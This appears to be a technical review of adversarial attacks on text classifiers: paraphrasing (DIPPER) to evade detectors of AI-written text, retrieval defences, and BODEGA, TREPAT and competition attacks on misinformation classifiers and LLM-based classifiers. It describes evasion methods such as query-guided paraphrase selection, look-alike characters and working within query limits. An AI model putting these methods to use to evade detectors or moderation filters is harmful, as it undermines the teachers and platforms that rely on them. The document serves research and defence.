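A detector of AI-written text is a classifier with two labels, "human" and "AI". The attacker usually has a machine-written text and wants the detector to label it human. Rewriting the text with another language model cannot change the correct label, even if the meaning drifts, because a machine still wrote the result. In contrast, a bad paraphrase of a film review may change the correct label, in which case it is not an adversarial example. Since a paraphrased essay can evade the detector and still be useless to the person who wanted it, evasion rates should be reported with a measure of text quality.

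Some detectors are ordinary classifiers trained on human and machine text. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how much its probability under a language model drops, since the drop tends to be larger for machine-written text. Watermarking depends on the company that runs the generator, which makes the generator slightly favour certain "green" tokens that the detector then counts. Paraphrasing can disturb all of these signals by replacing the words that carry them.

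### Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate

A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. The detection rate is the share of AI texts caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly flagged. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags every text has a detection rate of 100%.

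AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by averaging over all of them, which can hide a detector's behaviour at the thresholds people would use. Suppose two detectors each score 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts:

- Detector A scores 800 of the AI texts above every human text and mixes the other 200 randomly among the human ones.
- Detector B scores 100 of the human texts above every AI text and the other 900 below every AI text.

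Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. If one AI text and one human text are picked at random, detector A is certain to rank the AI text higher in 80% of pairs, and does so in half of the remaining 20%. Detector B ranks the AI text higher whenever the human text is one of the 900, out of 1,000, that score below every AI text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, or ten human texts, detector A catches about 802 of the AI texts, while detector B catches none because its ten highest-scoring human texts all score above every AI text.

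Real detectors can show a similar gap. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.83 for RADAR, an earlier detector, on a varied collection of texts. With the false positive rate held to 0.1%, RADAR caught only 0.9% of the AI texts. A low false positive rate matters because a false positive can mean that a teacher accuses an honest student of cheating.

### DIPPER

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. Earlier paraphrasers mostly handled one sentence at a time. DIPPER rewrites several together, can merge or split them, and uses the surrounding text as context.

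DIPPER's training data came from foreign novels with more than one English translation. Two translations of the same paragraph are natural paraphrases of each other, and Krishna and colleagues matched them sentence by sentence. They shuffled a group of sentences from one translation and trained DIPPER to reproduce the corresponding passage of the other. They also gave the model two numbers that described how much the passages differed in word choice and in order.

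After training, the user can set these numbers anywhere from 0 to 100. A word-choice setting of 20 changes roughly 20% of the vocabulary, and a higher setting for order rearranges the content more. An attacker can therefore make only as many changes as are needed to evade a detector.

Krishna and colleagues tested DIPPER on 300-token passages that GPT-2 XL, an older language model, wrote as continuations of Wikipedia article openings. They paraphrased each passage once, without consulting any detector. The first four columns of results give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The next gives the share of paraphrases whose encoder similarity to the original exceeded 0.76, the average for two human translations of the same paragraph. Three English teachers or editors also rated 20 paraphrases at each of three settings, and the last column gives the share of ratings that called the paraphrase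 at least "nearly equivalent".

| Setting (word choice, order) | DetectGPT | Watermark | OpenAI classifier | GPTZero | Similar by encoder | Equivalent by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 70.3% | 100% | 21.6% | 13.9% | – | – |
| 20, 0 | 28.7% | 97.1% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| 40, 0 | 15.4% | 85.8% | 17.8% | 7.3% | 98.4% | 78.3% |
| 60, 0 | 8.7% | 68.9% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 96.9% | 70.0% |
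| 60, 60 | 4.6% | 57.2% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 94.3% | not rated |

The drop in DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% is the paper's best-known result. It means the attack succeeded on at least 93% of the passages that DetectGPT had caught. The watermark held up best, because even heavy paraphrasing left enough green tokens to identify more than half of the passages.

Krishna and colleagues say that DIPPER achieves this without appreciably changing the meaning. The human ratings support that claim best for light paraphrasing. At a word-choice setting of 60, the encoder accepted 96.9% of paraphrases, but in 30% of the human ratings, the rater judged that the text differed significantly from the original or was only related in topic. The rating "nearly equivalent" also allowed minor factual differences, and only 28.3% of the ratings at that setting gave the top mark. Raters commented on changed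 proper names and occasional omissions. Nobody rated the reordered texts that produced the 4.6% figure.

The main result also depends on the age of the generator. DetectGPT caught 14.3% of passages by OPT-13B, a larger model, before any paraphrasing. It caught none of the GPT-3.5 passages at a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's classifier caught 30.0% of the GPT-3.5 passages before paraphrasing and 15.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing, and 88.4% of those paraphrases passed the encoder test. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

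Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, with a detector that performs like DetectGPT on GPT-2 text. It catches about 352 of the 500 and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written essays, so about one flag in five is a mistake. If the 500 students who cheated all run their essays through a paraphrasing tool at its heaviest setting, the detector catches only 23 of them and still flags the same 95 human-written essays, so about four flags in five are mistakes.

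### Looking the text up in the provider's records

The second half of the DIPPER paper proposes that companies running language models defend against paraphrasing by storing every text their models produce. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches its records for the most similar text, rather than looking for signs of machine writing, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The more closely a paraphrase preserves the meaning of the stored text, the easier it should be to match.

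Krishna and colleagues tried to detect paraphrased versions of long GPT-2 XL answers by searching a database of 3,000 stored texts. At a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, while watermark detection found 55.8%. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia.

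Their better search method, BM25, compares texts by the words they share and gives rarer words more weight. It beat a method based on a sentence encoder, which found 87.7% in the first test. The defence therefore benefited from the words that DIPPER left unchanged, and a paraphraser that replaced more of them would be a harder test.

The approach also avoids a theoretical objection. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that as machine text gets closer to human text in quality, even the best possible detector will do no better than guessing. Their argument concerns detectors that judge the text itself, whereas looking up a record works however human the text seems.

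The system has serious practical limits, which Krishna and colleagues discuss. Each company can recognise only its own model's output, and nobody keeps records for open models that people run on their own computers. Short texts match too many records by chance. At 20 tokens, the search found less than a quarter of paraphrases, and it needed about 50 tokens to work well. A model sometimes repeats a famous human text such as the Gettysburg Address, which the system would attribute to the machine. Anyone who can query the system may also learn something about what other users have generated.

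Detection may also weaken as the database grows. When the Wikipedia database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. Krishna and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month, so each month would add more than 130 times as many texts as their largest database held. They calculate that storage would take only about five terabytes a month and expect better search methods to limit the drop in detection, but they could not test this without a provider's records.

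### Eleven attacks compared

DIPPER's effect looks much weaker in a broader test. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 6 million texts from 11 language models in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. They assumed an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector.

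Their eleven attacks are British spelling, deleted articles, extra paragraph breaks, changed capitals, zero-width spaces, extra ordinary spaces, look-alike characters, altered digits, common misspellings, synonyms proposed by BERT, and paraphrase by DIPPER. The main comparison covers six of these attacks, and the table gives detection rates for six detectors. The detectors include a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text; GLTR and Binoculars, which use word probabilities from language models; and two commercial services, GPTZero and Originality.

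| Detector | No attack | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Misspellings | Look-alike characters | Extra spaces | Deleted articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 39.5% | 21.3% | 40.1% | 33.2% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 59.8% | 24.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 37.7% | 70.1% | 74.3% |
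| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 61.0% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 9.3% | 84.9% | 71.4% |

Paraphrasing substantially lowered the detection rate of only one detector, GLTR. It raised the accuracy of two others by more than ten points. Dugan and colleagues suggest that DIPPER's rewriting made the texts more like the detectors' training data. DIPPER is based on T5, a model of the same generation as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. A DIPPER paraphrase is itself machine-written, so it can replace the original model's traces with DIPPER's.

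This does not refute the earlier result, because Dugan and colleagues allowed five times as many false positives, tested mostly different detectors and did not have DIPPER reorder the text. Both studies tested GPTZero, but at different times and on different texts. The two studies show that a fixed paraphraser can be highly effective against one detector and useless or counterproductive against another.

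The quality of the altered texts varied too. Dugan and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and set the strength of each attack to keep the changes inconspicuous, which is a weaker test than asking readers whether the meaning was preserved. They used DIPPER with word choice set to 60 and order set to 0. In the earlier study, 70% of the ratings for paraphrases at this setting were "nearly equivalent" or better.

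The main text describes the synonym attack as swapping a small portion of the words, but the appendix gives the rate as 50% of the tokens. Since few of the words BERT proposes are true synonyms, many of these texts probably changed their meaning. The attack may therefore have lost much of the original content while reducing Binoculars' performance from 79.6% to 43.5%.

Some detectors could not operate at low false-positive rates. The rate for ZeroGPT, another commercial service, never fell below 16.9%. At their usual thresholds, the trained neural detectors often wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors for discipline.

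### Paraphrases chosen with a detector's help

An attacker who can query a detector can generate several paraphrases, submit them all and keep one that passes. Krishna and colleagues describe this stronger attack but did not run it, because it assumes access to the detector. They cite Sadasivan and colleagues for evidence that attackers with such access can keep revising a text until it evades detection. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues published a paraphrase attack guided by a detector.

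An attacker could evade detection much more often by generating several paraphrases of a passage and keeping one that the detector misses. After DIPPER's heaviest paraphrasing, watermark detection still identified 57.2% of passages. If each new paraphrase of a passage had an independent 57.2% chance of detection, the chance that all five attempts would be detected is 0.572⁵, or about 6%. The true figure would be higher, because some passages are harder to disguise than others and their paraphrases would be detected repeatedly.

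Selecting paraphrases that evade the detector can also reduce quality, because they may be the ones that differ most from the original. The attacker therefore has to check the meaning as well as the detector's output. An automatic check would have the problem seen in the DIPPER ratings, where the encoder accepted many paraphrases that people did not.

Public detectors are the most exposed to this attack because anyone can query them. A provider that detects AI-written text by searching its own records can limit queries, admit only verified users such as teachers, and look for a series of near-identical submissions. Attackers also cannot build a copy of that detector to practise on, because they do not have the records.

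### Detectors trained on altered text

RADAR trains a detector to catch machine text rewritten by a paraphraser, which is itself trained to evade the detector. In the RAID comparison, paraphrasing lowered RADAR's detection rate by only 3.6 points, and no other attack in the table lowered it by more than 11.6. But RADAR was unreliable even on text that had not been attacked. Of the unaltered ChatGPT text, it caught more than 99% of the Wikipedia-style articles but only 0.4% of the film reviews.

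PIFE, the detector in *Modeling the Attack* (2025), converts a text to a standard form and measures how far the original differs from that form in spelling, vocabulary, word order and meaning. Its classifier receives these measurements, as possible signs of tampering, along with the text. On semantic attacks, which include paraphrasing, PIFE caught 82.6% of AI texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a conventional detector trained on altered examples caught 48.8%.

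The comparison favours PIFE, but the result is hard to generalise for three reasons. The test set holds only about 109 original human texts, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to roughly one text, and a single unusual article could move the threshold. It is also unclear why PIFE should help against a fluent paraphrase, which has no misspellings or strange characters to standardise. The conventional detector was trained on unaltered human text and both altered and unaltered AI text. If PIFE's training data had the same make-up, it may have learned to treat signs of alteration as evidence of AI, and could wrongly flag text by a person who makes many typing errors.

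WaveDetect (2026) uses a small language model to assign a probability to each token, then treats the sequence of probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording. It breaks the signal into fast and slow fluctuations at each point in the text and classifies the pattern. Liu and colleagues expected this pattern to survive paraphrasing because it depends less on the particular words.

They trained one version on ordinary RAID texts and another on the full collection, which adds the eleven attacks and more varied ways of generating text. On held-out RAID texts, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first detected 7.8% of AI texts, the second 54.7% and Binoculars 35.8%. These figures appear to combine altered and unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from paraphrases. The second version was also trained on every type of attack in the test. If 100 was the total number of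 prompts set aside for testing, the test included only about 100 original human texts, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with any precision.

The broader training made the detector worse at identifying text from newer generators. On text from successive versions of GPT-4o, none of which was in the training data, the detector trained on ordinary texts had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the one trained on the full collection. The detector trained on ordinary texts also scored higher on GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, by about 0.04 to 0.06.

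## Attacks on misinformation classifiers, scored by BODEGA

In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) ran eight attacks on the same classifiers and texts so that the results could be compared. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers classifiers that judge whether a text is credible. Social-media platforms use such classifiers to filter content.

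### Tasks and victims

| Task | Input | "Not credible" means | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | a whole news article | it comes from a hyperpartisan outlet | 400 |
| Propaganda | one sentence from a news article | it uses a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving | 416 |
| Fact-checking | a claim with evidence from Wikipedia | the evidence refutes the claim | 405 |
| Rumours | a Twitter thread | the first post has no reliable source | 415 |

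The news articles are labelled by outlet, so an article keeps its label however an attack rewords it. If the attack removes the partisan language, a classifier that judges style may be right not to flag the article, but the benchmark still counts this as an error.

The attacks target a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and two versions of Google's language model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers. The four models' F1 scores range from 0.75 to 0.97 on fact-checking but only from 0.49 to 0.68 on propaganda.

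The attacker can submit any number of texts to the victim classifier and sees the label and score for each. In the untargeted test, any change of label counts, even from wrong to right, so the share of flipped labels is not quite an attack success rate. The targeted test uses only non-credible texts that the victim labels correctly, and the attack has to get them labelled as credible.

### How the score works

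Most studies fix a minimum similarity and count the flips. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows which minimum guarantees that the correct label survives, particularly for something as subtle as credibility. They measure the similarity of every successful example instead:

BODEGA score = label flipped (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

The meaning score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well a generated sentence matches a reference. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart and averages the results. The character score is

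1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text).

The BODEGA paper includes a hypothetical false alarm that reads "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven character edits in a text of 67 characters, so the character score is 1 − 7/67, or about 0.90.

An invented test of three texts shows how the scores combine.

| Text | Label flipped | Meaning | Characters | Score |
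|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The attack flips two of the three labels, a success rate of 67%, but its mean score is only 0.28.

Multiplying the three measures favors attacks that do reasonably well on all of them, since one low value lowers the whole score. It also lets a high success rate make up for low similarity. An attack that flips half the texts with a combined similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40, and so does one that flips every text with a combined similarity of 0.4, although all of the second attack's texts may be useless. Text B still scores 0.20 even if no reader would accept it as a version of the original.

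The character term rewards edits that readers may overlook, such as "ca||" for "call", but penalises even good paraphrases. For example, changing "Skip this film" (14 characters) to "Spend your evening on something else" (36 characters) gives an edit distance of at least 22, so the character score is at most 0.39. The rewrite's BODEGA score cannot exceed that limit, even with a perfect meaning score.

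### Eight attacks on the same victims

The table gives mean scores over the four victims in the untargeted test, with the average number of queries per text for the longest and shortest inputs. SCPN is the template-based paraphraser.

| Attack | Biased news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Queries, news | Queries, propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 910 | 76 |
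| Genetic attack | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1,741 | 887 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 2,052 | 132 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 793 | 62 |
| PSO | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 309 | 100 |
| BAE | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 589 | 33 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 391 | 27 |
| SCPN | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 12 | 12 |

BERT-Attack scored highest on three tasks and changed the classifier's decision on 90% of the news articles. The genetic attack narrowly beat it on propaganda but used more than ten times as many queries. PWWS scored slightly higher than TextFooler on every task but needed 1.7 to 2.6 times as many queries.

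DeepWordBug changed the texts least but flipped only 19% to 33% of the labels. On rumours, it flipped fewer labels than PSO (19% against 26%) but had a slightly higher BODEGA score, because its misspellings stayed much closer to the original text.

SCPN changed the classifier's decision on 82% of the news articles, but its BODEGA score was zero because its average meaning and character scores were only 0.09 and 0.02. Two unrelated passages of equal length would usually get a higher character score by chance, so SCPN, which was built for single sentences, probably returned only a small fragment of each article. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a competent paraphraser could do.

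Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples for each of the four tasks from BERT-Attack's runs against the LSTM. They judged that the attack had changed the meaning of 14 of the 80 so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours and five were fact-checking texts. Lower-scoring examples are presumably worse. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed the year in a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to 1987, but left 1986 in the evidence. The classifier was right to change its answer, yet the example still scored highly.

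### Larger victims

The next table shows the highest score that any of the eight attacks reached against each victim in the targeted test. A lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
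| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The results show that a larger model is not reliably safer, but Przybyła and colleagues overstate the pattern when they conclude that classifiers built on newer language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. They cite fact-checking, where the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT. However, the larger Gemma was far more robust than BERT on biased news, and in the untargeted test it was also more robust on propaganda. The targeted test also uses different texts for each victim, because it keeps only those that the victim classified correctly, which may leave little more than 100 texts for propaganda and for rumours.

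Model size mattered more for misspellings than for word substitutions. On fact-checking, DeepWordBug's misspellings flipped 58% of the LSTM's labels and 53% of BERT's, but only 9% and 6% for the two Gemma models. Word substitutions worked about as well on Gemma as on BERT, so the best attack's score doesn't show this difference.

Scores also depend on the direction of the attack. Against BERT, the best score on rumours was 0.20 when any change of label counted and 0.39 when the attack had to make a rumour look credible. On fact-checking, the targeted attack was harder, with a best score of 0.41 compared with 0.53 for the untargeted one.

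### The InCrediblAE competition

In 2024 the organisers of CheckThat!, a series of competitions on misinformation, used BODEGA for a task called InCrediblAE. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of six teams. The organisers added a fifth set of texts, tweets about COVID-19, and had the teams attack three classifiers, the LSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model trained on examples from BERT-Attack. The teams learned of the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline.

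*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes the winning approach, which combines several existing attacks. For example, it ran a genetic search on texts where a modified BERT-Attack had failed. TextTrojaners submitted BeamAttack, the beam search over RoBERTa's suggestions, and Palöri also took replacement words from a masked language model. SINAI replaced letters with look-alike characters, and MMU_NLP combined look-alikes with word substitution. TurQUaz used a genetic search to place look-alikes and split words with spaces.

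The organisers ranked the teams by mean score over all 15 combinations of task and victim. For the human ranking, they took 100 successful examples per team from the fact-checking task with RoBERTa as the victim. One participant and one organiser compared each example with its original, and a third person settled disagreements. The table columns after the mean score cover only fact-checking against RoBERTa. The last column is the share of flipped labels multiplied by the share of examples that people accepted. It estimates how often each team flipped the label while keeping the meaning.

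| Team | Mean score | Labels flipped | BLEURT meaning score | Meaning kept, by human rating | Flipped with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

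The human ranking nearly reverses the official one. SINAI had the lowest official score, below plain BERT-Attack (0.43), but the highest human rating. By the estimate in the last column, MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did best, and the top two in the official ranking did worst.

Fact-checking probably makes the contrast unusually sharp. Changing 1990 to 1991 hardly affects BLEURT's score but changes the claim, and the organisers found that OpenFact had often altered times and places. A word swap in a long news article changes the meaning less. The judges were contestants and organisers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but careless judging can't explain a gap between 99% and 7%. The ranking also doesn't account for text normalisation, which would undo many of the look-alikes.

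Training RoBERTa on BERT-Attack's examples gave it uneven protection against that attack. On propaganda, BERT-Attack flipped 32% of RoBERTa's labels, compared with 70% of BERT's. On fact-checking, it flipped 79%, compared with 77% of BERT's. Some of the difference between the models may come from using RoBERTa instead of BERT, rather than from the training. OpenFact, another attack, still flipped 93% of RoBERTa's propaganda labels.

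In their 2025 follow-up, Fazla and colleagues found that BeamAttack usually flipped the most labels, but OpenFact still had the higher BODEGA score against BERT and RoBERTa. They attribute the higher score to OpenFact preserving meaning better, but they base this on the automatic measure, and the human raters had accepted only 11% of OpenFact's examples.

### TREPAT and the query limit

Several entries depended on very large numbers of queries. BeamAttack averaged 15,458 queries per text when attacking RoBERTa on rumours. Platforms do not publish their posting limits, but Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, cite estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. At 100 a day, BeamAttack would need about five months for one thread, and PWWS about three weeks for one news article. Przybyła and colleagues therefore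 limit attacks to 50 queries per text.

Their attack, TREPAT, gets its candidates from a language model that runs on the attacker's side, so generating them costs no queries:

1. TREPAT splits the text into sentences and long sentences into phrases.
2. A language model writes five rephrasings of each fragment.
3. An edit-distance algorithm breaks each rephrasing into separate changes. TREPAT discards any that only add or delete words, or that alter too much of the text.
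4. A beam search applies the changes one at a time and keeps the five versions that most lower the victim's score for its original label.

In one example, the model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT can try the three changes ("surge in", "has caused" and "unease") alone or together. If one is enough to fool the classifier, the rest of the sentence stays as it was. If TREPAT runs out of changes, it asks for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

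Six language models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, so the researchers chose OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Asking the model to change the text's style worked best, with informal rewrites for articles and encyclopaedia text and formal ones for tweets. A simpler version of TREPAT submits rephrasings without breaking them up. The table compares both versions with BERT-Attack, with BERT as the victim and a limit of 50 queries.

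| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack: flipped | Score | TREPAT: flipped | Score | Whole rephrasings: flipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 35% | 0.23 | 39% | 0.23 | 56% | 0.16 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 31% | 0.23 | 44% | 0.33 | 64% | 0.38 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5% | 0.03 | 14% | 0.12 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Biased news | 709 | 0% | 0.00 | 19% | 0.17 | 30% | 0.26 |

Without a query limit, BERT-Attack flipped 96% of BERT's labels on news articles. With a limit of 50 queries, it flipped none because it used them all to rank the words. A version that chose words at random flipped 11%. Across all four victim classifiers, one of the two TREPAT versions had the highest or joint highest score in 15 of 16 comparisons. TREPAT led with limits of 10 to 100 queries, but BeamAttack scored higher at 250.

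In the propaganda row, whole rephrasings flipped many more labels than TREPAT's separate changes but scored lower because of the character penalty. Without that penalty, multiplying the average flip rate and meaning score gives about 0.30 for whole rephrasings and 0.28 for separate changes, so the order would reverse.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful examples without knowing which attack had made which. Among the pairs where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They judged it more natural 40% to 59% of the time, with the lowest figure on fact-checking, where TREPAT tended to repeat words ("an american 1986 american movie"). As with CLARE, these comparisons don't show how many texts kept their meaning. The language models also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which seldom suited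 the texts.

The 50-query test is still generous to attackers in one respect, because TREPAT needs the classifier's score, which platforms seldom reveal. Przybyła and colleagues say they kept this requirement partly so that attackers could not use the tool directly. The 50-query limit can also be too strict, because an attacker who can run a copy of the classifier has no limit, and one who attacks the same classifier repeatedly can learn from earlier attempts. XARELLO, an earlier attack, uses reinforcement learning to learn from past attempts and then needs far fewer queries per text, provided the platform does not update its classifier too often.

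### Rewriting attacks since TREPAT

Later attacks have moved further towards rewriting whole claims, often with less information from the victim classifier. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) uses two language-model agents to revise a claim over several rounds. It avoids reinforcement learning because each training step would need a query, and commercial services limit and charge for queries. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) criticises attacks that assume access to the classifier's scores, and tests translation, summaries and multiple-choice questions as ways to disguise a claim when the attacker sees only a yes-or-no answer.

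In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rephrase claims with 15 persuasion techniques. The rewrites made fact-checking systems substantially worse at judging claims and at finding the evidence for them. BODEGA cannot measure the effect on finding evidence because it supplies the evidence with the claim. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) also interferes with the search for evidence, and reports that claims rewritten to attack one fact-checking system also work against others.

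*AtomEval* (2026) breaks claims into atomic propositions and counts a flip only if the rewritten claim preserves what the original asserted. It re-evaluated several families of rewriting attack by this rule and found that ordinary success rates could be substantially too high, because they included rewrites that had changed the proposition.

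## Large language models as the classifier under attack

Researchers developed most of these attacks against small networks and BERT. In the BODEGA tests, word substitution worked about as well on fine-tuned Gemma models as on BERT, but simple misspellings worked much less well. Tests on other large language models partly confirm these findings. The results also depend on how the model is used as a classifier and on how many queries the attacker can make.

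### Three ways to classify with a large model

The simplest way to classify text with a large language model is to prompt a general-purpose model for a label, for example by asking whether a message is spam. This "zero-shot" use needs no labelled training texts. A developer can also fine-tune the model on labelled texts, often after replacing its last layer, which scores possible next tokens, with a classification head that scores the labels. To cut costs, a developer can use the large model only to label a training set, then train a small encoder such as BERT on those labels to classify new texts.

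*Q-FAKER* argues for small classifiers. On 1,000 texts from one dataset, a fine-tuned BERT was 98.4% accurate, compared with 98.1% for a prompted LLaMA-7B and 95.6% for Mistral-7B. Small models are also cheaper and faster to run. These accuracies are for unaltered text, so they don't show which model is harder to fool. It is also unclear whether training an encoder on texts labelled by a large model makes it more robust. The resulting classifier is still an encoder, so the results for BERT are probably the best guide.

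AdvGLUE (2021) and PromptBench (2023, later renamed PromptRobust) are now mainly of historical interest because newer studies rerun the search for adversarial examples on the model being tested. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection of adversarial examples built against BERT-type models, so a large model's score on it measures how well those attacks transfer to it. PromptBench altered the instructions given to the model, not the texts to be classified.

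### What changes for the attacker

A prompted model outputs text, so the attacker may see only a label. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, say that modern large models do not expose the probabilities that attacks such as TextFooler rely on. Some services do return probabilities. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns them instead of prose in response to questions about a text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, used those probabilities to guide their attacks on it.

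Each query also costs money or takes computing time. On GPT-4o, the more elaborate of Sultana's two attacks cost $0.070 per text and the simpler one $0.015. A search that tries one letter after another needs far more queries. Hu and colleagues sent Jev 633,022 queries for their character attack and 381,284 for the other eleven attacks in their benchmark combined.

The third difference is that a large model may give different answers to the same text. Suppose a text lies so close to the decision boundary that the model mislabels it in 30% of runs. If an attacker submits it ten times unchanged, the chance of at least one wrong label is 97%. A study that accepted a single wrong answer could therefore record a successful attack without any edit to the text.

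Hu and colleagues guard against this by submitting each finished text three more times and requiring at least two wrong answers. The unstable text in the example would still pass that test 22% of the time, so they also measured how common such instability is. When they resubmitted unaltered questions that Jev had already answered correctly, 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. Random variation therefore explains very little of their results.

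### Word substitution

*PivotAttack* compares eight label-only attacks, each limited to 100 queries per text. It runs every attack from scratch on each victim model, including a prompted Gemma 3 and prompted and fine-tuned versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Its own attack starts by looking for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the label in place. For a group S, it estimates

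p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when the words in S remain and the attack randomly masks the others.

The attack starts with single words and adds more until p_S is very likely to be above a threshold. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone was not enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. To save queries, a statistical procedure focuses the tests on groups whose ranking is still uncertain. The attack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings.

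This method assumes that the words that keep a label stable are also the ones whose replacement will change it. A test on an LSTM modestly supports this assumption, since choosing the pivot words at random lowered the attack's success rate on MR from 50.6% to 46%.

The table gives PivotAttack's success rates against BERT and the large models.

| Victim | Yelp | Yahoo! Answers | MR | Amazon reviews | SST-2 |
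|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |

On every dataset, Qwen was easier to fool when prompted than when fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version was clearly more robust than BERT on Yelp, MR and Amazon reviews, about as robust on SST-2 and less robust on Yahoo! Answers. The choice of attack made less difference than which model was attacked. Against the fine-tuned Qwen on MR, the weakest of the eight attacks succeeded on 24.5% of texts and PivotAttack on 32.1%.

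The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo! Answers required changing only 1.1% of the words, or about one word in a text of average length, and all eight attacks had success rates above 82% there. The prompted model had to choose among ten categories without any training on the task, so its choices may have been unstable even before the attacks. If the success rate also counts texts that the model had already mislabelled, as the formula printed in the LimeAttack paper does, poor zero-shot accuracy would raise it further.

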